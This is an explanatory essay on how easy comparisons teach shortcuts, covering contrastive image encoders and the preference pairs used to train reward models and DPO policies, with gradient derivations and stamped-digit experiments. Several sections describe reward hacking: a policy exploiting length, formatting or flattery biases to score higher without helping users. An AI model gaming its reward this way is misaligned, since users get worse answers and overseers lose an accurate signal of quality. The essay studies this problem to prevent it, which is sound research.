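# How easy comparisons teach shortcuts, in contrastive learning and in preference data

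## How models learn from pairs, and what counts as a shortcut

Many machine-learning systems learn from comparisons. The developer shows the model two or more items, indicates which one matches or is better, and adjusts the model until it tends to pick correctly. Image encoders learn this way which photographs belong together, and language models learn which of two answers people prefer. The model can pick correctly using any property that separates the items, so when they differ in many ways, it may rely on a superficial one, such as colour, length or bold type. Researchers have studied this weakness closely in contrastive learning, the method behind many image encoders, and have raised a similar worry about the comparisons developers use to train chatbots.

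*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test for the models that grade chatbot answers, includes several answers to the question "What happened to Schrödinger's cat?" One correct answer runs to several paragraphs, with bold type and a heading. It gives the year 1935, describes the box with its radioactive atom, Geiger counter, hammer and poison, and names the idea involved, quantum superposition. One wrong answer is a single plain sentence that calls the idea quantum entanglement instead. Suppose a developer marks the long answer as better and trains a model on the pair.

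The model could learn some physics from this pair, but it could equally well learn that better answers are longer, have headings, or mention a hammer. Each of these rules picks the right answer, and the label records only which answer won. More pairs will soon rule out the hammer, but they won't rule out length if the correct answer is usually longer in those pairs too. Liu and colleagues also include a one-sentence version of the correct answer that differs from the wrong sentence in one word, "superposition" for "entanglement", so a preference for long answers doesn't help the model choose between them.

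### Contrastive learning

An encoder is a network that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers called a vector. Contrastive learning trains the encoder to place an item, the anchor, near a matching item, the positive, and far from non-matching items, the negatives. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a method that needs no labels. SimCLR crops a photograph at random, distorts its colours and blurs it, then repeats the process with different random settings to produce an anchor and a positive. The negatives are the two altered versions of every other photograph in the training batch, so a batch of 8,192 photographs provides 16,382 negatives for each positive pair. The standard loss, InfoNCE, measures how well the encoder picks the positive out of a set that also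 contains the negatives.

Developers train an encoder to match crops of photographs mainly to get its vectors, which they reuse for tasks such as recognising objects. They hope that the encoder can match crops well only by representing what is in the picture.

Some negatives make this harder than others. If the anchor shows a brown dog, a snowfield is an easy negative for an encoder that already registers colour, and a different brown dog is a hard one. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) defines hard examples as those that the encoder cannot easily distinguish with the features it currently extracts. *LLaVE* (Lan, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on encoders for images and text, ranks the non-matching candidates by their similarity to the query and calls the top five hard and the bottom five easy. Because the vectors change during training,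 a negative that is hard early on can become easy later.

### Preference learning

Preference learning starts with a prompt and two answers, usually written by language models, called generators. A rater, who may be a person or another language model, marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected, and the result is a preference pair. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) lists open datasets that include UltraFeedback, which uses a judge model of GPT-4's class, and HelpSteer2, which uses human raters.

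*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual route from such pairs to a better chatbot. Developers first train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. They train it to score chosen answers above rejected ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that one answer wins depends only on the difference between the two scores. The odds are even when the scores are equal, and the higher-scoring answer is almost certain to win when they are far apart. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve the language model, called the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it started.

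Rafailov and colleagues propose a shorter route, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model. Training raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, compared with a reference copy of the model. The policy then also works as a reward model, because an answer can be scored by how much more likely the policy is to give it than the reference copy is.

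### Shortcut features and reward hacking

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, explain shortcuts with a toy example in which a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. A person would go by shape, but the network can also go by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules work on new images with the same layout, but the position rule fails when the shapes appear in other corners. Position is a shortcut feature here, meaning a superficial property that separates the training examples but is not what the designers want the network to learn.

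A model can use a shortcut and still be right about its training data. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, describe preference data in which length and formatting "genuinely predict" the chosen answer. Whether a feature counts as a shortcut therefore depends on what someone wanted the data to teach. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, want a policy to learn to prefer correctness, safety and helpfulness, and to stay indifferent to formatting, length and style. But length is hard to separate from helpfulness, since the long answer about the cat does explain more and the person who asked may be glad of it. Length becomes a problem when a model gives it more credit than the content warrants, which researchers call length bias.

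Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, extend the idea of a shortcut from image classifiers to reward models, and add an agreeable tone and flattery of the user's opinions to the list of possible shortcuts. Deng and Yang (2024) make the same connection in a blog essay, with length as their example.

In contrastive learning, a shortcut can do more than teach a bad rule. The encoder may fail to represent a useful feature because another already solves the training task. This is called feature suppression. Chen and colleagues suspected that colour could cause it. Two crops of one photograph tend to share their colours, so an encoder could match them by colour and learn little about the objects. SimCLR distorts the colours to prevent this.

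Reward hacking means raising the training score without improving what the score was supposed to measure. Ye and colleagues apply the term as soon as a reward model picks up a spurious feature. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) reserve it for cases where the policy then exploits such a feature, so that its answers earn higher scores without serving users better. The narrower usage is more helpful, because a reward model can have a length bias that no policy has yet exploited.

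### The parallel, item by item

*CLHA* (2024), a proposal for training language models on ranked answers, explicitly treats preferred answers as positives and the others as negatives, as in contrastive learning. The two kinds of training are also mathematically related. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) derives DPO's loss as a special case of a loss based on InfoNCE.

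| Contrastive learning | Preference learning |
|---|---|
| Anchor | Prompt |
| Positive | Chosen answer |
| Negatives, often thousands | Rejected answer, usually one |
| Encoder | Reward model, or the policy itself in DPO |
| Similarity between two vectors | Score of an answer to the prompt |
| Possible shortcut: colours that two crops share | Possible shortcut: the greater length of the chosen answer |

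The analogy between contrastive pairs and preference pairs is inexact. A contrastive negative is usually drawn at random, and it counts as a negative because it is a different item from the anchor, however alike the two may look. A preference label records a judgement of quality, which can be mistaken and which another rater might not share. The rejected answer also responds to the same prompt as the chosen one, so the two normally share a subject, unlike a dog and a snowfield. This makes even a poor answer a fairly hard negative by contrastive standards.

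The shortcuts also work differently. An encoder that relies on colour has to compare each candidate with the anchor, favouring a blue candidate when the anchor is blue but not when it is brown. A reward model that relies on length can ignore the prompt. This shortcut helps only if the length difference goes the same way in many pairs, so the model learns little from a single long chosen answer but can learn a lot from a dataset in which the chosen answers are mostly the longer ones.

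Reward models and contrastive encoders also differ in how they start and how they are used. Rafailov and colleagues note that a reward model often begins as a trained language model with one extra layer that produces the score. Such a model may represent correctness well and still put too much weight on length, whereas an encoder trained only on crops may never learn to represent shape. After training, developers generally use the encoder as it is, but they train a policy to maximize the reward model's score.

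### Two senses of "easy"

The literature calls a preference pair easy for two quite different reasons, and much depends on keeping them apart.

Verhoeven and colleagues call a pair easy when people scored the chosen answer far above the rejected one, which means the pair has a large quality gap. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measure this gap for worked solutions to mathematics problems, using a judge model that rates each solution from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factuality and whether each step follows from the last. They distinguish the gap within a pair from the difference in capability between the two models that wrote the answers. A strong model sometimes writes a bad answer and a weak model a good one, so two pairs from the same two models can have very different gaps.

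RM-Bench uses "easy" to mean high surface separability, where length, formatting or style alone is enough to tell the chosen answer from the rejected one. Liu and colleagues write every answer in a short version, a long plain version and a long version with headings and bold type, then compare each version of the correct answer with each version of the wrong one. A pair is Easy if the correct answer has the more elaborate style, Normal if the styles match, and Hard if the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The long and short answers about the cat form an Easy pair, and swapping their styles would make it Hard without changing the mistake about entanglement.

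Curci and colleagues define separability for a whole dataset as how often one spurious feature, such as the use of bullet points, would identify the chosen answer by itself. Ideally, the feature would do no better than chance.

The two kinds of easiness often occur together. A simple way to make preference pairs is to take the chosen answer from a strong generator and the rejected answer from a weak one. The chosen answer will usually be better, but it may also be longer, tidier and full of the strong generator's habitual phrases. Liu and colleagues object to earlier tests of reward models because a model could do well on them by recognising the strong generator's style.

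But two responses can differ greatly in length and hardly at all in quality. A prompt in *One Bias After Another* (2026) produces such pairs by instructing a language model to make a solution at least two or three times longer while keeping the same answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a similar procedure, which pads a concise answer with redundant phrases without otherwise changing its meaning. In a pair from RM-Bench, the layouts are similar but the quality gap is large for anyone who needs working code. The question asks for a function that rounds halves away from zero. The formatted versions of the right and wrong solutions each have a short opening sentence, a numbered list of steps and a block of commented code. The right solution has a step for halves, while the wrong one uses Python's built-in round function, on the mistaken assumption that it rounds halves away from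 zero.

Easiness in contrastive learning depends on what the encoder can already do, so neither property quite matches it. The nearest equivalent would be a pair that the reward model already ranks correctly and confidently. A large quality gap does not guarantee such a ranking, since a reward model that cannot follow code may do no better than chance on the rounding question.

A developer assembling a dataset would address the two properties differently. If large quality gaps cause the harm, the developer should look for closer pairs, although *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that labels can become noisy and expensive when the answers are too similar. If surface differences cause it, the developer can keep the large gaps and match the answers in length and format.

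### The claim in three steps

The worry about easy preference pairs combines three claims, each of which could fail even if the one before it holds.

Pairs that are easy to tell apart by surface features permit shortcuts almost by definition, provided that the differences point the same way across the dataset. Pairs with a large quality gap may also permit them, but it is an open question whether a wider gap brings larger differences in length and style. A simple classifier that uses only surface features can help answer this question.

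Models take those shortcuts. Testing for this requires pairs in which the cue is absent or favours the wrong answer, like RM-Bench's Normal and Hard pairs. A usable cue in the training data is not enough evidence, since a model might weigh the content as well, or instead. A good score on new pairs from the same source is not enough either, because the cue works there just as it did in training.

Optimisation then exploits the shortcuts. Showing this would require a policy that produces longer or more heavily formatted answers that score higher but are no better, and a way to judge their quality without relying on the same reward model. The penalty for drifting from the starting model may limit this exploitation. Rafailov and colleagues say one of its purposes is to keep the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model's scores are accurate.

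## Theory: why a solved comparison stops teaching

Contrastive encoders and reward models both learn by gradient descent. For each batch of examples, the training program computes the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In both kinds of training, a comparison adds less to the gradient as the model assigns a higher probability to the right answer. This is reasonable because a pair the model already gets right needs little more training. But if the model gets its pairs right by a shortcut, their small gradients do little to teach it anything else.

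### How InfoNCE weights each negative

InfoNCE works like a multiple-choice question. The encoder gives every item a vector of length one, and the similarity of two items, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely their vectors point the same way. If the anchor has similarity s⁺ to the positive and s₁ to sₘ to the m negatives, the loss is

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(sₘ/τ) ) ]

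The fraction is the probability that the encoder assigns to the positive, so the loss is close to zero when that probability is close to one. The developer chooses the temperature, τ, and a low temperature magnifies small differences in similarity.

Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, derive the gradient of the loss with respect to each similarity. For a negative, the gradient is the probability that the encoder gives to that negative, divided by the temperature τ. For the positive, it is minus the sum of the negatives' gradients.

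Suppose the positive has a similarity of 0.9, a hard negative 0.7 and an easy negative 0.1. The encoder then assigns these probabilities:

| Temperature | Positive (0.9) | Hard negative (0.7) | Easy negative (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 53.4% | 35.8% | 10.8% |

The gradient on the hard negative's similarity is about 400 times as large as the gradient on the easy one's at temperature 0.1, and about 3.3 times as large at 0.5. The ratio is exp(0.6/τ), where 0.6 is the gap between the two similarities and τ is the temperature.

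Without the hard negative, the encoder at temperature 0.1 would assign the positive a probability of 99.97%, and the pull on the positive would be more than 300 times weaker than before. If colour alone had produced those similarities, learning shape could barely lower the loss on this comparison.

Easy negatives can still add up. At temperature 0.1, about 400 of them together have as much effect as the single hard one. SimCLR can use more than 16,000 negatives at once, and if all but one had a similarity of 0.1, their combined effect would be about 40 times that of the hard negative.

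Developers can therefore make the task harder by lowering the temperature, without changing the data. Wang and Liu also examined both extremes. As the temperature approaches zero, only the nearest negative counts, and a model they trained on that version of the loss learned nothing useful. As it approaches infinity, all negatives count equally, and the resulting encoders did much worse on later tasks than those trained with the ordinary loss. These encoders became competitive when Wang and Liu restricted the loss to the hardest negatives, which suggests that the emphasis on hard negatives accounts for much of InfoNCE's success.

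A low temperature has a drawback, because the nearest negatives are often of the same kind as the anchor. When the anchor is a photo of a brown dog, training pushes other brown dogs away from it, even though a developer who wants to recognise dogs would like them close together. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, Wang and Liu found that a temperature of 0.07 spread the vectors more evenly than 0.2, which left similar images in clusters.

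### The gradient from a preference pair

For a reward model, the Bradley-Terry loss is a function of d, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's:

loss = −log σ(d), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Here σ is the logistic function, and σ(d) is the predicted probability that the chosen answer wins. This loss is InfoNCE with one negative, a temperature of 1, and scores in place of similarities.

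The size of the update depends on the factor 1 − σ(d), where d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's and σ(d) is the predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred. The factor is 0.5 when the scores are equal, falls to 0.018 when the chosen answer leads by 4 points, and rises to 0.982 when it trails by 4. Because each prompt has only one negative, the factor weights pairs across the dataset instead of negatives within a prompt, so pairs the model misjudges count for more than pairs it has solved.

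DPO has the same structure. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse a simplified policy in which each answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features, plus a constant for each prompt. They show that DPO on such a policy amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the chosen and rejected answers' features. What follows therefore applies to both reward models and DPO policies, as long as they are this simple.

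### A reward with two inputs

Take a reward model that sees only an answer's length and its quality, and scores the answer as

score = (length weight × length) + (quality weight × quality)

This example makes the task easier than it is in practice, because no real model can measure quality directly. Suppose the chosen answer in every training pair is 3 units longer and 1 unit better, a difference of (3, 1), and both weights start at zero.

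The first step moves the weights in the direction (3, 1), because the update is the gradient factor times the difference between the answers. Every later step is shorter but goes in the same direction, so the weights stay in the ratio 3 to 1 however long training lasts.

When the weights reach (1.2, 0.4), the chosen answer leads by 3 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.4 = 4 points, and 3.6 of those points come from length. The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.018, so the reward model looks excellent by its training record. The loss is also nearly flat, and the gradient factor is about 28 times smaller than at the start.

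A better but shorter answer might differ from its rival by (−1, 2). The score difference is then −1.2 + 0.8 = −0.4, so the model ranks the worse answer first. Further training on the same pairs only widens this gap. At weights of (2.4, 0.8), the difference is −0.8.

Weights of (0, 4) would have ranked this pair correctly by 8 points. They would also have given a lead of exactly 4 points on every training pair, and so the same loss, as would any weights that satisfy 3 × length weight + quality weight = 4. Gradient descent reaches (1.2, 0.4) because that is the closest of these solutions to the starting point.

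Other kinds of pair would change the weights differently. The table shows the effect of each kind at (1.2, 0.4). Its last two columns give the change to each weight before scaling by the step size.

| Difference in (length, quality) | Score difference | Gradient factor | Push on length weight | Push on quality weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1): longer and better | 4.0 | 0.018 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
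| (0, 1): same length, better | 0.4 | 0.401 | 0 | +0.40 |
| (−1, 2): shorter and better | −0.4 | 0.599 | −0.60 | +1.20 |

A length-matched pair has about 22 times the gradient factor of an original pair, and it raises only the quality weight. Once that weight passes 0.6, the model ranks the (−1, 2) pair correctly. But the length weight stays at 1.2, so an answer that is 1 unit better but 3 units shorter would still lose until the quality weight passed 3.6. By then, the length-matched pairs would be nearly solved, with a gradient factor of 0.027.

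To lower the length weight, the data must include pairs in which the shorter answer wins, such as pairs in which it is better. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) explains that pairs of equal quality also lower the weight if a coin flip decides their labels. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is 3 units longer and the model scores it 3.6 points higher. If the coin flip picks the longer answer, the gradient factor is 0.027 and the length weight barely changes, but if it picks the shorter one, the factor is 0.973 and the weight drops sharply. The weight therefore falls on average, and it falls faster the more strongly the model already favoured length.

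### Why hard pairs can still teach little

Although the gradient factor is 22 times larger for the length-matched pair, the update is only about 7 times larger. The update is the gradient factor multiplied by the difference between the two answers, and that difference is √10, or about 3.2 units, in the original pairs but 1 unit in the length-matched pair.

The same thing happens in real reward models. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of an update depends both on how wrong the model is and on how far apart its internal representations of the two answers are. Among pairs on which the model was about equally wrong, those with more distant representations produced larger gradients. On RewardBench, a test set for reward models, reasoning pairs had the closest representations and the smallest gradients on average.

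Two programs that are identical except for one faulty line are hard to compare, and the model may rank them wrongly. But their representations are so alike that the corrections for the chosen and rejected answers nearly cancel. The representations of a refusal and a compliant answer to a dangerous request are far apart, so that pair can produce a large update even when the model is no more wrong about it than about the programs. Adding difficult pairs to a dataset therefore does not guarantee that they will change the reward model much.

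### Starved features

Researchers described this process in ordinary classifiers before anyone applied it to preference data. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) considers a class in which every example has one feature and only some examples also have a second. Either feature alone is enough to identify the class, but after training, the network does not confidently recognise an example that has only the second. The paper calls this gradient starvation. Once the network can classify most examples correctly using the common feature, little gradient remains for learning the rarer one.

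*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows that a small change in the data can make a network ignore a feature it would otherwise use. In its example, a network learns to separate two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line separates the classes, the network uses both horizontal and vertical position. When the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line is enough, it reaches almost zero loss using horizontal position alone and ignores vertical position.

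Starvation is mild in the two-input reward model, because the quality weight rose to 0.4 before learning slowed. It would be worse if the network had to learn its quality feature from scratch while length was available from the first step.

### When the best loss allows either feature

A shortcut can survive complete training, because an encoder can reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss without representing every useful feature. Robinson and colleagues prove this in their first proposition, which covers items with several independent features, such as colour, shape and texture. For any one of these features, one encoder reaches the lowest possible loss while representing it, and another reaches the same loss while suppressing it entirely.

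The proof constructs both encoders. With infinitely many negatives, the loss has two parts. One is lowest when positives have identical vectors, and the other when the vectors spread evenly over the sphere of possible directions. An encoder that represents only colour gives two versions of one picture the same vector, because they share their colour. If colours vary evenly enough, its vectors also cover the sphere evenly. This encoder does as well as possible on both parts without representing shape, and an encoder that represents only shape does equally well. The loss does not distinguish between them, just as the preference data did not distinguish between weights of (1.2, 0.4) and (0, 4).

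The result assumes that each feature is rich enough to fill the sphere by itself, which a feature with only ten possible values can't do. If pictures came in only ten colours, about a tenth of the negatives would share the anchor's colour, and the encoder would need shape or texture to distinguish them from the anchor. Suppression is most plausible when the shortcut nearly identifies the individual item, as the exact mixture of colours in a photograph may.

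The second proposition covers comparisons in which colour cannot help because the positive and all the negatives share the anchor's colour, though that colour may change from one comparison to the next. Robinson and colleagues prove that every encoder with the lowest loss then suppresses colour. It must spread the brown items over the entire sphere and do the same with the white items, so an item's colour cannot be inferred from its vector's position.

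This explains why hard negatives can make an encoder lose features it has already learned. When negatives match the anchor on the encoder's current features, the encoder has to learn new ones to tell them apart, but training no longer rewards it for keeping the old ones. In Robinson and colleagues' experiments, harder comparisons improved some features at the expense of others.

In the two-input example, length-matched preference pairs leave the length weight at 1.2, whereas a contrastive encoder would have dropped the feature. An encoder has limited room on the sphere, and using any of it for a useless feature makes the vectors less evenly spread. In a reward model, a preference for length doesn't affect the comparison between two equally long answers, because it adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out. Matching lengths therefore keeps the data from teaching a length bias but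 does not remove one the model already has.

Xue, Joshi and colleagues study which of the equally good encoders training is likely to reach in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023). They analyze a linear encoder trained with a loss closely related to InfoNCE, and focus on the solution with the smallest weights overall, which corresponds to (1.2, 0.4) in the reward example. In their example, the developer wants to tell dogs from cats, and the background, such as grass or forest, is irrelevant.

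If the vectors have too few dimensions to hold every feature, the small-weight solution keeps the features that vary most across the pictures. It drops the difference between dogs and cats if that difference is not among them, even though another solution with the same loss keeps it. Longer vectors would solve this problem. Xue and colleagues also identify a second problem, which occurs when the random alterations that produce the positives disturb the animal but leave the background intact, and the backgrounds vary enough to identify each picture. The small-weight solution then leaves out the animal, however long the vectors are. SimCLR's colour distortion is a remedy for this problem.

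### What two generators give away

All of this assumes that the training pairs contain a usable shortcut. Curci and colleagues show that one can easily arise when a developer takes every chosen answer from one generator and every rejected answer from another.

Suppose the first generator uses bullet points in a proportion p_c of its answers and the second in a proportion p_r. A classifier that sees nothing but the bullet points guesses that the answer with bullets is the chosen one, and flips a coin when both answers have them or neither does. With rates of 0.9 and 0.3, and answers written independently:

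- Only the chosen answer has bullets in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of pairs, and the classifier is right.
- Only the rejected answer has them in 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of pairs, and the classifier is wrong.
- The answers match in the remaining 34%, and the classifier is right half the time, which adds 17%.

Its accuracy is 63% + 17% = 80%. The general formula is

accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 |p_c − p_r|

and with these rates it gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The vertical bars mean that the direction of the difference is irrelevant. If the rejected answers had more bullets, the classifier could simply reverse its rule.

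Curci and colleagues assume that the two answers are independent, but for a feature that is either present or absent, the formula holds without that assumption. A prompt that asks for a list might lead both generators to use bullets. That produces more ties, but it reduces the two cases where only one answer has bullets by equal amounts, so the accuracy stays the same.

The formula doesn't include quality. If two generators used bullets equally often, this classifier would stay at 50% even if one generator were much more able. It would not stay at 50% if they were equally able but used bullets at different rates. The shortcut therefore depends on how well surface features separate the two generators' answers, and a large quality gap matters only if the stronger generator also formats its answers differently.

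More pairs from the same two generators don't help, because the generators' habits differ by the same amount however many pairs are sampled. The expected accuracy is 80% with a thousand pairs or a million, and the larger dataset only makes the pattern more consistent.

An overall average can also hide the shortcut. Suppose the first generator's rate of bullet use is 0.6 higher than the second's on mathematics prompts and 0.6 lower on coding prompts. If the dataset is split evenly between the two subjects, bullets have no predictive value overall. But a model can distinguish the subjects and use bullets to reach 80% accuracy within each.

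### When a pool of generators helps

In their second proposition, Curci and colleagues consider a developer who draws a new pair of generators from a pool for each prompt, with a judge choosing between the two answers on quality alone. The generator that tends to use bullets then wins some comparisons and loses others. If bullet use is unrelated to quality across the pool, the differences in bullet use between chosen and rejected answers average to zero, and the classifier's accuracy falls to 50%.

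Both conditions matter, and adding more generators guarantees neither. If the judge favors bullets, the labels reintroduce the shortcut. The shortcut also remains if the stronger generators in the pool tend to use more bullets. Suppose the answer from the heavier bullet user wins 80% of the time, with the same rates of 0.9 and 0.3. The average difference is then 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the classifier still reaches 68%. Curci and colleagues acknowledge this case, giving the example of stronger models that write longer answers, and leave it to future work. The gap is important because we would expect ability and length to be linked in many pools.

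The formula also covers only one feature at a time. A model can combine bullets, bold type and length, so it may separate the answers much better than it could with any one of them.

### Why balancing the average is not enough

Moya and colleagues work out how much a model would rely on such a shortcut by deriving the weights that DPO would learn with unlimited data, assuming the score differences stay small. They find two ways that a spurious feature such as length gets weight.

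A policy can learn a shortcut directly from an average difference between chosen and rejected answers. Before training, the policy equals its reference copy, so every pair has a gradient factor of 0.5 and the first update follows that average difference. If chosen answers are longer on average, the policy starts to favour longer answers from the first step.

The other route works even when a developer has balanced the average length of chosen and rejected answers, provided that length differences correlate with quality differences. Suppose the chosen answer is longer by 1 and better by 3 in half the pairs, and shorter by 1 and better by 1 in the other half. A model that used quality alone would be more confident about the first kind of pair than the second. It can even out its confidence by penalising length, and in Moya and colleagues' equations the weights on quality and length come out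 equal and opposite. The model would then score the longer of two equally good answers lower.

These two effects can also cancel. In the same equations, length gets no weight if length differences are proportional to quality differences apart from random noise, because length then adds no information to an exact measure of quality. Real models measure quality imperfectly, so length may help them predict it. A length bias could therefore arise even in data where people never cared about length.

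Moya and colleagues also split the loss of performance after training into two parts. One comes from the finite sample and shrinks as the dataset grows. The other arises when the relation between length and quality changes after training, and no amount of data from the original source removes it. If that relation stays the same, the length weight does no harm.

### Which feature is easiest

In the two-input example, length received more weight than quality because the pairs differed by 3 in length and 1 in quality, but those numbers depend on the units. If we measure length in units ten times larger, the same pairs, with the same labels, differ by (0.3, 1). Training then produces length and quality weights in the ratio 0.3 to 1, and the model correctly ranks the shorter, better answer higher.

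Inside a neural network, the scale of each property depends on how strongly the network already represents it and how readily training can strengthen it, rather than on anyone's choice of units. Theories of shortcut learning approximate this scale in different ways. Xue and colleagues use how much a feature varies across the data, while *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* uses how often it occurs. These measures can disagree, and a developer can't use either to predict whether a particular reward model will learn length more easily than correctness.

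It is also unsettled which solution gradient descent tends to reach in larger models. Xue and colleagues prove their results for the solution with the smallest weights, and note that researchers still disagree about whether gradient descent tends toward that solution in problems of this type. Moya and colleagues' formulas are exact only for simple policies with small score differences, whereas a solved pair has a large difference.

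For images, a simple classifier can give a rough measure of how easy a feature is to use before training begins. Robinson and colleagues found that such a classifier could read colour accurately from the vectors of an untrained encoder. The equivalent for a reward model would be to measure how well a simple classifier can read length and correctness from the underlying language model before it is trained on any preference pairs. The language model has already learned a great deal from text, so correctness may be much easier for it to use than shape is for an untrained image encoder.

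## Controlled image experiments with planted easy features

The idea that easy comparisons teach shortcuts comes largely from two sets of image experiments from 2020 and 2021. The researchers used images with known features so they could check which features the encoder had learned.

Their test, linear readout, freezes the trained encoder and trains a linear classifier to predict one feature, such as colour, from the encoder's vectors. High accuracy means the vectors hold the feature in an easily usable form. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because vectors can contain a feature that a linear classifier cannot recover, as Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*.

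### Digits stamped on photographs

SimCLR's colour distortion removes a shortcut that its developers knew about. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) examined what happens when an easy feature survives the alterations.

The first dataset, DigitOnImageNet, consists of ImageNet photographs of objects, each with one handwritten digit copied onto it in nine fixed places. The digit was added before the usual cropping and distortion, so both versions of a photograph carried the same digit. Ideally, the encoder would learn to recognise both the digit and the object.

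Chen and colleagues then varied how many different pieces of handwriting they used as stamps. When they used only a few, many photographs in a batch carried the same stamp, so the encoder had to use the photographs themselves to tell them apart. The stamp alone was nearly enough to identify a photograph when they used many different ones.

As the number of stamps rose, the encoder's vectors became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising objects. Changing the batch size made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier on the stamped photographs with object labels, and its accuracy hardly changed with the number of stamps. A network could still learn to recognise the objects, but the contrastive task didn't require it.

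### A large digit beside a small one

The second dataset, MultiDigits, places two handwritten digits at random positions on a blank canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit is always 20 pixels wide, while the other ranges from 20 to 80. The only alterations are cropping and resizing. The table gives the linear readout accuracy for the small digit.

| Width of the other digit | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | Supervised training |
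|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 98.7% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| 40 pixels | 98.3% | 96.2% | 99.2% |
| 50 pixels | 87.5% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| 60 pixels | 24.9% | 88.5% | 99.1% |
| 70 pixels | 19.8% | 74.5% | 99.1% |
| 80 pixels | 20.3% | 39.9% | 99.0% |

At temperature 0.2, SimCLR eventually learns almost nothing about the small digit compared with an untrained network, which scores about 17% on it. Accuracy on the larger digit stays above 97% throughout. The lower temperature delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it, and gives slightly worse results when the digits are the same size.

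The encoder can cope with several objects, but it has trouble when one is much more prominent than the other. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues put up to 16 digits of equal size on the canvas, and SimCLR's accuracy never fell below 96%.

### A few random bits

The third dataset, RandBit, has an even simpler shortcut. Chen and colleagues drew a random whole number for each image, wrote it in binary, and added a channel for each bit alongside the image's red, green and blue channels. Each added channel had the same value at every pixel. The alterations did not change the added channels, so the two versions of an image always had identical bits.

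A few bits were enough to ruin the encoder's representation of the picture on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits made the encoder ignore the picture completely.

A small number of bits is enough because each added bit doubles the number of possible codes. In a batch of 1,024 images, five bits allow only 32 codes, so about 32 other images share the anchor's code, and the encoder has to use the image content to rule them out. Fifteen bits allow 32,768 codes, so about 97% of the time no other image in the batch shares the anchor's code, and the bits alone identify the positive.

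Increasing the batch size soon becomes impractical, because each extra bit doubles the number of codes. Chen and colleagues estimate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images. Other contrastive losses didn't solve the problem either, nor did MoCo, which stores negatives from earlier batches. A lower temperature helped slightly when there were extra bits but gave worse results when there were none.

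In preliminary experiments, BYOL also did worse, even though it uses no negatives, so easy negatives can't be the whole explanation. BYOL still trains the encoder to give two versions of an image similar vectors, and the bits that are the same in both make that easy.

A variational autoencoder of the same size, which is trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it, was harmed much less. This is probably because copying the bits would reproduce the extra channels but would not reduce the error on the picture.

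Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their images are not fully realistic. RandBit is close to a worst case because its shortcut is identical in both versions of an image, nearly unique to that image, and very easy for a network to detect. Few natural features have all three properties.

### When labels allow a shortcut too

Supervised training can give very different results when an easy feature also predicts the label. In DigitOnImageNet, the labels named the objects, and the stamps were no substitute for recognising them, so the supervised results don't show that labels protect a network from shortcuts in general.

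*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones always with trucks, so either half was enough to predict the label. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not change their predictions. Larger networks and ensembles of networks had the same problem.

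Labels can also cause an encoder to lose something it has already learned. Xue and colleagues trained a small encoder on simulated data with two classes, each split into two subclasses, much like dogs and cats split into fluffy and smooth-haired. They used the class labels to choose the positives, so a fluffy dog and a smooth-haired dog would count as a match. After 45 passes through the data, the encoder separated all four groups. With further training, it merged the subclasses within each class.

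Length and quality can both predict which answer people chose, so preference data are more like the digits and vehicles than the stamped photographs. The nearly perfect supervised scores in Chen and colleagues' experiments therefore provide little reassurance about reward models.

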